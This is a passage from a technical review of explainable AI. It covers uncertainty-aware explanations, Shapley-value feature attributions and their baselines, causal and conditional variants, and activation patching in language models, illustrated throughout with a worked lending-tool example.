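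The guarantee, which *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* limits to calibration, is that one of the two probabilities at the ends of the interval is perfectly calibrated, namely the one that matches what the applicant goes on to do. Nobody knows in advance which one that is. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) overstates this by describing the interval as guaranteed to contain the true probability. If half of all such borrowers default, a sample of five will include exactly four defaulters about one time in six, and the interval from 67% to 83% will then miss the true rate of 50%. The calibration guarantee also requires past and new cases to be interchangeable, so it no longer holds if a recession begins after the lender collected its records.

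### Calibrated Explanations

Calibrated Explanations, a method described in *Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024), attaches such intervals to the prediction and to each feature's weight. The program calibrates the prediction, then changes one feature at a time and calibrates the result of each change. A feature's weight is the difference between the original prediction and the average prediction after that feature is changed.

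Suppose the applicant's chance of default is 0.75, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.90. With a deposit, it would be 0.40, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.50. The missing deposit's weight is the difference between the two estimates, 0.35. The program subtracts the ends of the second interval, 0.50 and 0.25, from 0.75 to get the weight's interval, which runs from 0.25 to 0.50. The lender could tell the applicant that the missing deposit raised their estimated risk by 35 percentage points, and that the figure could reasonably be anything from 25 to 50.

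The method can also list the changed cases themselves, which serve as counterfactuals. Each case has its own probability and interval to indicate confidence.

### Confidence in the explanation

An interval around a feature's weight can also describe how accurately the explanation software has measured the model. LIME and KernelSHAP, two popular methods for scoring features, feed the model many random variations of an input and fit a linear formula to its outputs. Because the variations are random, two runs on the same input can give different scores.

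*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and SHAP that give each score a credible interval, a range that contains the score with a stated probability. In one example, the input is a defendant from COMPAS, a set of American criminal records used to predict reoffending. After 100 variations of the input, the features' intervals overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. After 2,000, the intervals were narrow enough to show that the most important feature was that the defendant was female.

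The program can estimate in advance how many more variations it needs. If it has tried $S$ so far, the number still to go for an interval of width $W$ is

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2} - S.$$

Here $s^2$ measures how badly the linear formula fits, $\bar\pi$ is the average closeness of the variations to the original input, and $z$ depends on the confidence level. Since $W$ is squared, halving the interval's width requires about four times as many variations in total. Slack and colleagues report that their explanations were 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP.

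These intervals shrink toward zero as the number of variations grows, whatever data the model learned from. A lender with 60 past loans could use BayesLIME to learn almost exactly how much the deposit counts in its model, while the model's estimate of the applicant's risk remained poor. One can also be confident in a prediction and have only a rough explanation of it. BayesLIME also estimates the error of the linear formula itself, which may remain however many variations are tested, because a straight line cannot fit a sharply curved function.

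Bobek and Mozolewski address a different fault in explanations. Some programs explain each output by a rule that holds for similar inputs, and the rules for neighbouring cases can contradict each other. For example, a program might explain the refusal in row 4 of the lending tool by "no guarantor, therefore refuse", and the approval in row 2 by "job and deposit, therefore approve". Both rules cover the applicant in row 2, who has no guarantor. Bobek and Mozolewski's method finds such overlaps and adds a condition to the rule that is too general. Here it would add "and no deposit" to the first rule. Over 1,350 configurations, the method reduced their measure of contradiction by 10.6% on average, so most of the contradiction remained.

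### Does confidence explain anything?

A confidence of 80% doesn't explain why the tool refused the applicant. Most researchers who combine uncertainty with explanation therefore use uncertainty to qualify another kind of explanation, as in BayesLIME and Calibrated Explanations.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* that when epistemic uncertainty is high, the program should replace the usual explanation with a statement of the uncertainty: "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training". They reason that the usual methods explain the model, which is a good guide to reality only where it had plenty of data.

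The quoted sentence is doubtful as an explanation of the output. The model might refuse or approve an applicant unlike any the lender has seen, and the lack of data would be part of the background either way. By Lewis's test for contrastive explanations, the lack of data can't explain why the tool refused the applicant rather than approving them. It does explain why the refusal is unreliable, and if the refusal turns out to be a mistake, it may explain the mistake.

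Uncertainty explains an output when the output depends on it. For example, models with a reject option give no answer if the evidence is too weak. "The tool made no decision because your case was too close to call" is then an ordinary causal explanation. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) treats it as one and presents MINABRO, a method that finds the sufficient reason with the fewest features for a linear model's abstention.

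Zhu and colleagues also use aleatoric uncertainty to choose between types of explanation. They recommend counterfactuals when it is high, because cases with different outcomes then lie close together and a small change should be enough to alter the output. When it is low, they recommend feature scores, which should then be more stable.

They tested this on ten public datasets with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the cases in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. When they measured uncertainty from each case's nearest neighbours, higher aleatoric uncertainty was associated with closer counterfactuals on every dataset, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. But their counterfactual was the nearest training case with a different label, so a measure based on neighbours' labels was likely to predict its distance. When they measured uncertainty with ensembles,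 the correlations ranged from −0.69 to 0.30 and were positive instead of negative on two datasets.

The results for feature scores were more mixed, but they improved when Zhu and colleagues excluded the 30% of cases with the most epistemic uncertainty. On a wine dataset, the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and the instability of the scores rose from −0.31 to 0.52. Their evidence for withholding explanations is weaker, since it comes mainly from two extreme cases, a glass sample unlike the rest and an odd image of a digit, whose explanations made little sense. They did not ask anyone whether "the model lacks training" was a satisfying answer.

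### What would make the model certain?

The model's uncertainty can also be explained. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) presents CLUE, a method that looks for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain of its output. This resembles a counterfactual search, but the aim is a more certain output rather than a different one.

To keep the changes realistic, CLUE uses a second network that has learned to compress typical inputs into short codes and rebuild them. The program searches among the codes. If $x_z$ is the input rebuilt from code $z$, and $x_0$ is the original, it minimises

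$$\mathcal{H}(y \mid x_z) + d(x_z, x_0),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the model's uncertainty and $d$ is a distance. It begins with the code for the original input and adjusts it step by step. For an unclear handwritten digit, the result was a similar digit with its lower part corrected, which showed that the lower part had made the model uncertain.

Antorán and colleagues argue that when a model is uncertain, the uncertainty is the right thing to explain. An uncertain prediction may depend on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting values, and an explanation of the prediction would mostly reflect those accidents. A follow-up, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), likewise holds that the uncertainty should be explained before the prediction. It extends their method, CLUE, to find several different changes to one input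 that would reduce the model's uncertainty.

In a user study, machine-learning graduate students saw one case that a model was uncertain about and a similar case that it was certain about. They then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. The versions of the study differed in how the researchers chose the certain case. Each version had 18 questions and was taken by ten students.

| Source of the certain case | Correct predictions |
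|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| Chosen by a person | 62% |
| Chosen at random | 62% |
| One step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest | 53% |

CLUE's advantage is large, but all the participants had technical training. CLUE did less well in computer tests that weighed the uncertainty removed against the size of the change. It was the best of three methods in only 4 of 10 comparisons, including both image comparisons.

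### Ensured explanations

Löfström and colleagues apply a similar idea to the intervals in Calibrated Explanations. They measure uncertainty by the width of the interval and use the term "ensured explanation" for a change that narrows it. They also sort changes by their effect on the prediction. If the new interval spans the decision threshold, either outcome remains possible, so they add "potential" to the name.

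Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 0.5, and the applicant's is 0.60, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.72. The table gives an invented example of each type.

| Type of change | New interval | New estimate | Ensured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-factual | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.30 | yes |
| Counter-potential | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.46 | no |
| Semi-potential | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.52 | yes |
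| Semi-factual | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.56 | yes |
| Super-potential | 0.45 to 0.90 | 0.62 | no |
| Super-factual | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.68 | yes |

The counter-potential change matters most to an applicant. Its estimate is below 0.5, so an ordinary counterfactual search would report it as a way to get the loan. But the interval shows that the lender's evidence doesn't settle which side of the threshold the applicant would be on.

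A program can generate dozens of changes for one case, so Löfström and colleagues rank them by

$$(1 - |w|)(1 - U) \pm |w|\,\hat P,$$

where $U$ is the width of the interval, $\hat P$ is the probability of the outcome originally predicted, and $w$ is a weight between −1 and 1 whose sign replaces the ±. They recommend a weight of 0.5, which favours narrow intervals and a *higher* probability of the original outcome. For our applicant, that puts the super-factual change first, with a score of 0.79 against 0.58 for the counter-factual one. The applicant would learn how to make their predicted default more certain. A weight of −0.5 puts the counter-factual change first.

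In experiments with random forests (ensembles of decision trees), Löfström and colleagues counted the changes of each type. On wine-quality data, the program found an average of 13.0 single-feature changes per case with 100 calibration cases, of which 4.7 were ensured. With 500 calibration cases, it found 15.2, of which 6.4 were ensured. Counter-potential changes fell from 0.35 to 0.12 per case for wine and from 1.97 to 0.33 for Californian house prices. This is what one would expect if the intervals reflect a lack of data. The experiments did not test whether ensured explanations help people make better decisions.

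CLUE and ensured explanations describe inputs for which the model would be more certain, but they don't reduce its uncertainty about the original input. In one of Löfström and colleagues' examples, the way to "ensure" a prediction about a wine is to reduce its chlorides from 0.06 to below 0.04. But that would be a different wine, and the quality of the original would be just as uncertain. Similarly, a lender may be more certain about people with ten years in one job, but it learns nothing new from this about an applicant with one year. For that, it needs records of similar borrowers or further facts about the applicant. These methods are more useful to the lender's data scientists, who, as Antorán and colleagues suggest, can use them to find groups with too few records and collect more. They can also help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, because correcting the file changes the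 evidence about them.

### Counterfactuals from uncertainty estimates

Sokol and Hüllermeier use uncertainty to improve ordinary counterfactuals. Researchers want a counterfactual to be plausible, clearly in the new class and robust to small changes in the model. They usually use a separate, improvised measure for each aim, and Sokol and Hüllermeier argue that good uncertainty estimates could replace many of these measures. A counterfactual with low epistemic uncertainty resembles real cases, so it is plausible, and if its aleatoric uncertainty is also low, it lies outside the regions where classes mix, so it is unambiguous. If both stay low for all inputs around the counterfactual, a retrained model will probably give the same output.

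Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, turned this into an algorithm. The algorithm starts from the applicant's data and raises the probability of the desired output while keeping epistemic uncertainty low nearby. Once the probability reaches 0.5, it also reduces aleatoric uncertainty. A second version adds a penalty for distance from the original input.

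Sokol and colleagues compared both versions with four existing methods, including CLUE, on nine datasets, using ensembles of 20 small neural networks. The version without distance did best at reaching the desired class and avoiding ambiguous cases, but its counterfactuals were far from the original inputs, changed many features and varied too much between similar people. Adding distance largely corrected the remoteness and the variation, but made the method somewhat worse at reaching the desired class and avoiding ambiguous cases. Uncertainty therefore can't replace distance, as they accept. A counterfactual chosen only for low uncertainty may describe a typical, safely approved applicant who has little in common with the person who was refused.

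Sokol and Hüllermeier also acknowledge that reliable uncertainty estimates are hard and sometimes impossible to get, that an outsider who can only query a black box usually can't obtain them, and that explanations full of probabilities may confuse laypeople. Confusion is less likely if the program uses uncertainty only to choose the counterfactual, because the applicant then gets an ordinary statement of what would have changed the output. But the applicant still doesn't know how far to trust the output unless the lender also reports the uncertainty.

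### Deciding when to explain

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use epistemic uncertainty to decide whether and how to explain an output. If uncertainty is below a threshold, the program explains the output. If not, it either switches to a more thorough method or defers the explanation. Deferring saves computation, because a method such as LIME may run the model 5,000 times for one explanation, while 50 runs are enough to estimate the uncertainty. If the program defers half the explanations, the total number of model runs falls to about 51% of the original.

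To test this, they added noise to the inputs and checked whether the explanation's ranking of features stayed much the same. The table shows the results for a random forest when they kept only the least uncertain half of the cases. The first and last rows follow from the reported precision and recall.

| | Wine | Dry beans | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable explanations among all cases | 65% | 81% | 88% |
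| Stable explanations among those kept | 74% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Share of all stable explanations lost | 43% | 39% | 43% |

The filter removed nearly every unstable explanation on the beans and rice data. It helped much less on the wine data. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to noisy quality ratings, which leave the model similarly uncertain about most wines. When they used LIME on a neural network for the wine data, the explanations they kept were slightly less stable than the full set. The filter also discarded about two-fifths of the stable explanations in every case.

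They also found that explanations of low-uncertainty cases were more faithful. Replacing the top-ranked features with typical values changed the model's output more in those cases than in uncertain ones. Part of this difference may not be due to faithfulness, because outputs that start furthest from the middle can change the most.

Deferring explanations raises a fairness problem that the figures on cost and stability don't measure. Epistemic uncertainty is highest for applicants unlike those in the lender's records. These applicants may belong to groups the lender has rarely served. If the lender refuses them and defers only the explanation, the applicants it has the weakest grounds to refuse get the least information. It would be more consistent to defer the decision too and pass the case to a loan officer.

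An unstable explanation may still be correct. If the model gives erratic outputs in a region with few records, an accurate account of what it does there will also be erratic. Suppose an extra £10 of savings would have turned a refusal into an approval, and another £10 would have turned it back. This explanation is useless as advice, but it gives the applicant strong grounds for challenging the refusal.

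## Feature scores: one number read as cause, contrast and counterfactual

Explanation software often gives one number per feature, such as "no deposit: −0.5; no guarantor: −0.5". These feature attributions look like a list of causes with their sizes, but they also depend on a contrast and a set of counterfactuals. The program calculates them by comparing the applicant with somebody else (the contrast) and running the model on forms that nobody submitted (the counterfactuals).

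### How the scores are calculated

The most popular scores come from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes Shapley values as a default tool for scoring features.

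The calculation starts from a baseline, which can be another applicant. It replaces the baseline's values with the actual applicant's, one feature at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the features. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature's value is replaced.

We code the lending tool's output as 1 for "not refused" and 0 for "refused". The applicant in row 4 has only a job. If the baseline is row 2 (a job and a deposit), this applicant lacks only the deposit. Removing the deposit changes the output from 1 to 0, so the missing deposit scores −1 and the other features score 0. If the baseline is instead row 3 (a job and a guarantor), the missing guarantor scores −1.

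In the comparison with row 1, which has all three features, the deposit and the guarantor both have to change. Removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, because the other still prevents a refusal. The output falls only when the second is removed. Each feature is removed second in half of the orders and accounts for the whole drop in those orders, so each scores −1/2.

In general, with $n$ features, the score of feature $j$ is

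$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $S$ runs over every set of features that excludes $j$, and $v(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

The scores always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's. A feature that never changes $v$ scores 0, and two features that always make the same difference get the same score. Shapley's formula is the only one that has these properties and also adds the scores of two models when the models are added together. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues question that last requirement in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), since it suits models that add up their features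 but not others. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, all of them get the same score, even when one value is far larger than the rest.

### The baseline as an unstated foil

The table shows the row 4 applicant's scores against four baselines.

| Baseline | Job | No deposit | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and deposit (row 2) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Job and guarantor (row 3) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
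| All three (row 1) | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Average of all eight rows | +1/12 | −7/24 | −5/12 |

The applicant and the tool stay the same, and only the comparison changes. The baseline serves as the foil, but the person reading the scores may never learn what that baseline was.

Software usually compares the applicant with an average, as in the last line. Five of the eight rows avoid refusal, so the average output is 5/8 and the scores add up to −5/8. The job gets a small positive score because it helps in some of the combinations the program tries, even though it made no difference to this refusal. Kumar and colleagues interpret such scores as answers to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average output. They object that the average may be an outcome no case ever has. For example, no applicant to the lending tool gets an output of 5/8.

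Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that the person asking should choose the baseline deliberately. For example, a student who gets a B+ from grading software should see a comparison with work that got an A−, rather than with everybody's work. They tried this on a model of Lending Club loans that had refused a borrower with a high income. The borrower's income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00 when compared against all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when compared against accepted applicants only. The latter scores are small compared with the 0.11 for recently opened accounts, but the first comparison would have suggested that the three features played no part.

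An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. When a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals in an hour, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average score of only 3. Yet in more than 60% of comparisons with single baselines, it had the largest score of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

Scores also depend on how the output is coded. If 1 meant "approved" and 0 meant anything else, the missing guarantor would score 0 against every baseline, because approval never depends on a guarantor. An applicant would have to know both the coding and the baseline to tell which contrast a score explains.

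### Counterfactual steps, causal readings

Every step of the calculation runs the model on an altered input. To score row 4 against row 1, the program must look up rows 2 and 3, where one of the two missing things is present. Each lookup gives a counterfactual result, what the tool would output if the input were different, but the average doesn't show the individual results.

Suppose a stricter lender refuses everyone who lacks a deposit, a guarantor or both. Against a baseline with all three features, the applicant's missing deposit and missing guarantor again score −1/2 each. Having either a deposit or a guarantor would have prevented the first lender's refusal, but the applicant would have needed both to prevent the second's. Because the scores are identical, the applicant can't use them to work out whether one change would have been enough. The scores don't identify but-for causes either,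 since both factors are but-for causes of the first refusal and neither is a but-for cause of the second.

A score's sign can mislead too. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, while the average output is 0, so their input scores +2. Any change to $x$ would lower this output, but the person might conclude from the positive score that a higher $x$ would raise it.

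In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), a simulated user had to work out from the scores alone how changing an input would affect the model's output. The simulated user was right 53% to 65% of the time with SHAP and 93% to 99.7% of the time with LIME. Human participants also did better with LIME. LIME's scores are the slopes of its linear formula, so they describe the effect of a small change, which is closer to what the user had to work out.

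Rathi (2019), in *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, used one set of scores for all three purposes. To answer "Why P not Q?", the program lists the features with positive scores for P and those with negative scores for Q. It then looks for counterfactuals by changing only the second group. For an iris flower, it attributed the predicted species mainly to petal width and the rejection of another species mainly to petal length. It then lengthened the petal from 1.4 cm to 3.0 cm or more. (The first "counterfactual" in the published list is the original flower, unchanged.)

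The contrastive part follows Temple's reading of "rather than" as "and not". It gives two separate answers, each relative to an average, and doesn't identify where the fact and the foil differ. The counterfactual part is sounder, because the program runs the model on each altered flower and keeps the flower only if the output is Q. It uses the scores only to decide where to search.

### Filling in a missing feature

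When the baseline is a single applicant, that applicant supplies the values the program needs. When it is an average over many applicants, someone has to decide which of them supply the values. There are two main options:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The interventional version sets the features in $S$ to the applicant's values and draws the values of the others ($\bar S$) from everybody. The conditional version draws them only from people who share the applicant's values on $S$. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two agree only when the features are independent.

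Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that has two yes-or-no features and uses only one. In lending terms, suppose the form has questions about a deposit and a savings account, and the model uses only the deposit answer. Half of applicants have both and half have neither. The average outputs for an applicant with neither are as follows.

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
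|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No deposit | 0 | 0 |
| No savings account | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The conditional and interventional scores differ because of the third line. In the conditional version, if we learn that there is no savings account, we also know that there is no deposit, so the expected output drops. The missing account then scores −1/4, the same as the missing deposit. In the interventional version, the missing account scores 0 and the missing deposit scores −1/2.

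Janzing and colleagues consider this decisive, because a feature that the model ignores cannot have caused its output. Merrick and Taly illustrate the consequences for fairness with a model that recommends hiring movers only if they are men. For a man who is also a good lifter, the interventional scores are 0.10 for being male and 0 for lifting. The conditional scores are 0.05 for each, which makes the model look half as biased as it is.

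Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models and found smaller errors with the interventional one. This adds little to their argument, because they defined each feature's true contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, and so assumed from the start that an unused feature contributes nothing.

A serious weakness of the interventional version, however, is that it mixes values from different people and so creates applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years in the same job. The model was never trained on such cases, yet its outputs for them affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues describe how researchers exploited this by building models that discriminate against real people but not against the impossible applicants, so that the scores look fair.

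Credit for an unused feature can also be useful. An auditor may want to know that a model's decisions track race even if race is not an input, for example when a lender uses neighbourhood as a proxy for it. But the conditional scores then depend on which features the analyst lists. In the example above, the missing deposit scores −1/2 if it is the only feature and −1/4 if the form also asks about a savings account, although the model is the same.

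Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP conditionally but computed an approximation that amounts to the interventional version. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that recent releases of widely used packages default to the interventional version. Statisticians continue to develop the conditional one. The interventional version suits an applicant who asks what the tool did with the form. Even the meaning of a zero score depends on which version produced it, as Raskutti and colleagues emphasise.

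### Causal Shapley values

Neither version asks why deposits and savings accounts go together. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, bring this in by defining

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\big],$$

where "do" now means an intervention on the person's real circumstances, with all its effects on their other features. Janzing and colleagues, by contrast, intervene only on the typed values.

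Suppose that opening a savings account leads people to save up a deposit. Then removing the account also removes the deposit, and the missing account scores −1/4. If careful habits instead lead people to have both, removing the account doesn't affect the deposit, and the missing account scores 0. The conditional version gives −1/4 in both cases because it uses only the correlation.

Causal Shapley values also divide each score into a direct effect, through the model's use of the feature, and an indirect effect, through other features that the feature changes. In the first case, the account's whole score is indirect because the model does not use the account.

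Heskes and colleagues tested their method on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional scores were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. The causal scores attributed the predictions partly to the season, which affects temperature. They differed between the two days because 13°C is cool for October but mild for December.

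A related method considers only orders in which causes come before their effects, which gives more credit to the root cause. Heskes and colleagues show that this can make the scores unstable. For example, a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input scores 1/4. If we add a causal link of zero strength from the first input to the second, the model and the data stay the same, but the scores become 0 and 1/2.

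Causal Shapley values require at least a rough causal order of the features, and a judgement about whether features at the same stage influence each other or share a common cause. Wrong assumptions lead to wrong scores. Even with the right assumptions, the scores explain how a person's circumstances affect the model's prediction, not whether that person will default. A different model may use the same circumstances differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 93,510 pairs of models that made equivalent predictions, and the three highest-scoring features were not the same in 76.8% of the pairs. These differing rankings can't all show what matters most in the world, even if each is correct for its own model.

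### Do scores and counterfactuals agree?

We can rank features by necessity (how easily changing them changes the output) or by sufficiency (how reliably they produce it). *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) argues that counterfactual methods focus on necessity and feature attributions on sufficiency. The lending tool's applicant in row 4 shows how the two rankings can differ.

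| Feature | Does changing it alone prevent refusal? | Share of rows with this value that the tool refuses | Score against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | yes | 3/4 | −5/12 |
| No deposit | yes | 2/4 | −7/24 |
| Job | no | 1/4 | +1/12 |

The guarantor and the deposit are equally necessary in this case, but the missing guarantor occurs with refusal more often and has the larger score.

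Mothilal and Tan tested LIME and SHAP on 200 cases from each of three datasets about income and credit. They measured necessity by letting a program change only one highly ranked feature and counting how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. They measured sufficiency by holding that feature fixed and checking whether changing the others still produced counterfactuals.

On German credit data with 20 features, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced a counterfactual almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero on the German credit and income data. On Lending Club data, the dominant feature was the grade the company gives each loan. Changing LIME's top feature nearly always produced a single counterfactual there, but sufficiency still stayed below 20%.

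The comparison disadvantages the scores more than it first appears. For German credit, it compared one feature with 17 others combined, which naturally have more ways to change the output. Among the top three features, higher-ranked ones were generally more necessary, as one would hope.

Mothilal and Tan also scored each feature by how often it changed across counterfactuals. For the German credit data, the scores from DiCE had a correlation below 0.25 with those from LIME and SHAP, and the correlation was negative in some tests. DiCE is designed to produce varied counterfactuals, so it tends to change features that other methods rank low. The average LIME and SHAP scores were also almost uncorrelated with each other for a hospital admissions model with 222 features.

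The two approaches must agree under some conditions. In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove this for Shapley values that use counterfactuals as baselines and are computed only from the final decision. If every counterfactual changes as few features as possible, these Shapley values match a count of how often each feature changes, where the credit for each counterfactual is shared equally among its changed features.

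The lending tool shows why that condition matters. Row 7 has a guarantor but no job, so it differs from row 4 in two features. When row 7 is the counterfactual to row 4, the change count divides the credit equally between those features, but the Shapley calculation gives it all to the guarantor because losing the job contributed nothing. With row 3, which changes only the guarantor, both methods give the guarantor all the credit. Shapley scores can therefore be used to remove unnecessary changes from a counterfactual. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) makes a similar case for medical images, where an imperfect counterfactual differs from the original throughout and another attribution method can pick out the differences that affected the output.

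Later tests have found much the same as the early results from 2020. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that many common methods fail to identify necessary or sufficient features reliably. In *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict whether drilling will find oil or gas, and found that LIME's and SHAP's rankings sometimes differed from the order of necessity or sufficiency. The results in *GradCFA* (2026) are more favourable. On three datasets, SHAP and a counterfactual-based score ranked the same feature first, though they differed further down. On the fetal-health dataset, two features dominated, and the program could not find a counterfactual when either was frozen. The methods seem to agree best when a few features largely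 determine the output, and explanations are also easiest to find in those cases.

Agreement among scoring methods is weak evidence that they are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP and two other methods on features inside a language model. In one part of the experiment, the methods' scores correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly to the effects of changing the features.

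## Language models: experiments on their internals and their own accounts

A language model takes a text (the prompt) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and a higher logit makes it more probable. The computation passes through many layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token of the prompt. Researchers with a copy of the model can read and change these numbers, so they can experiment on the steps between input and output. Most people who use a language model can't do this, but they can ask it to explain its answer in words.

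### Copying one activation

The commonest experiment is activation patching. Researchers run the model on two prompts, and copy an activation from the first run into the second. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark:

1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its activations.
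2. Run it on the Louvre prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one layer at one position, with the saved one.
3. See how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have changed.
4. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose it is +3 on the Colosseum prompt, −1 on the Louvre prompt, and +2 on the Louvre prompt after the copy. The share of the difference that the copy restores is

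$$\frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%.$$

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses a score of this kind. The score is 1 when the patched run matches the first run and 0 when the copy makes no difference, but it can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) uses a similar fraction to measure how much of an unwanted change a patch removes.

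The 75% figure is a causal result because the researchers set a variable inside the network and observed the effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) formalizes this as a structural causal model in which a patch replaces the value of one internal variable.

The result is contrastive in two ways. "Rome" and "Paris" are a fact and a foil for a single prompt, and the two prompts are a pair of real cases, like the applicant and the colleague who got the loan. The result is also counterfactual, because neither prompt alone produces a run with the Louvre in the text and a Colosseum activation in one layer.

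### Different prompts, different findings

An activation carries many kinds of information at once. A patch can detect only the information that differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give these examples:

| Prompts compared | What the patch can locate |
|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" | where the model deals with the landmark |
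| "The Colosseum is in" and the same words in Italian | where it stores the language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of" | where it determines which fact about the landmark to recall |

An activation that matters in one row may have no effect in another. If both prompts ask for a country, the experiment will not detect any part of the network that makes the answer a country.

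An explanation also depends on which words the researcher compares. Take the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Some parts of the network raise the scores of all names. This raises the probability of "Mary" but doesn't change the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John" (the logit difference). A researcher who measures the probability will therefore include these parts in the explanation, while one who measures the logit difference will not.

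Another disadvantage of probabilities, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, is that adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference, but it can also mislead. Suppose a patch damages the Louvre run so badly that the model gives both cities the same logit. The difference moves from −1 to 0, which counts as restoring 25%, although the patch restored no information about the Colosseum. Researchers can catch this by looking at the two logits separately.

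### Two directions of copying

Researchers can also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, and see which patch breaks the answer "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore the answer, while noising applies the but-for test inside the network by checking whether the answer depends on that activation.

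Denoising and noising can give different results, for reasons we saw with the lending tool. Imagine a network that has learned the tool's table and has one activation for each feature. The applicant in row 2 has a job and a deposit, and the applicant in row 8 has none of the features. If we copy only the job or only the deposit activation from row 2 into the run for row 8, the applicant is still refused, because both are needed. Denoising one activation at a time therefore finds nothing. Copying either activation from row 8 into the run for row 2 causes a refusal, so noising finds both.

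The results reverse for row 1, which has all three features. Copying the guarantor activation from row 1 into row 8 prevents the refusal, so denoising identifies the guarantor. Noising identifies no feature, because when any one feature is removed from row 1, the other two are still enough for approval or referral.

Real networks contain backups like the one in row 1. When researchers disable certain attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between words), other heads partly take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A but-for test would then show only about 30% of what the disabled heads had contributed.

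Denoising can also mislead, because an activation late in the network already reflects everything the earlier layers computed. Copying it may restore the answer completely even if the important computation happened elsewhere. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* therefore leaves out the final layer, where patching the answer position does little more than read out the original answer.

### Circuits that change with the examples

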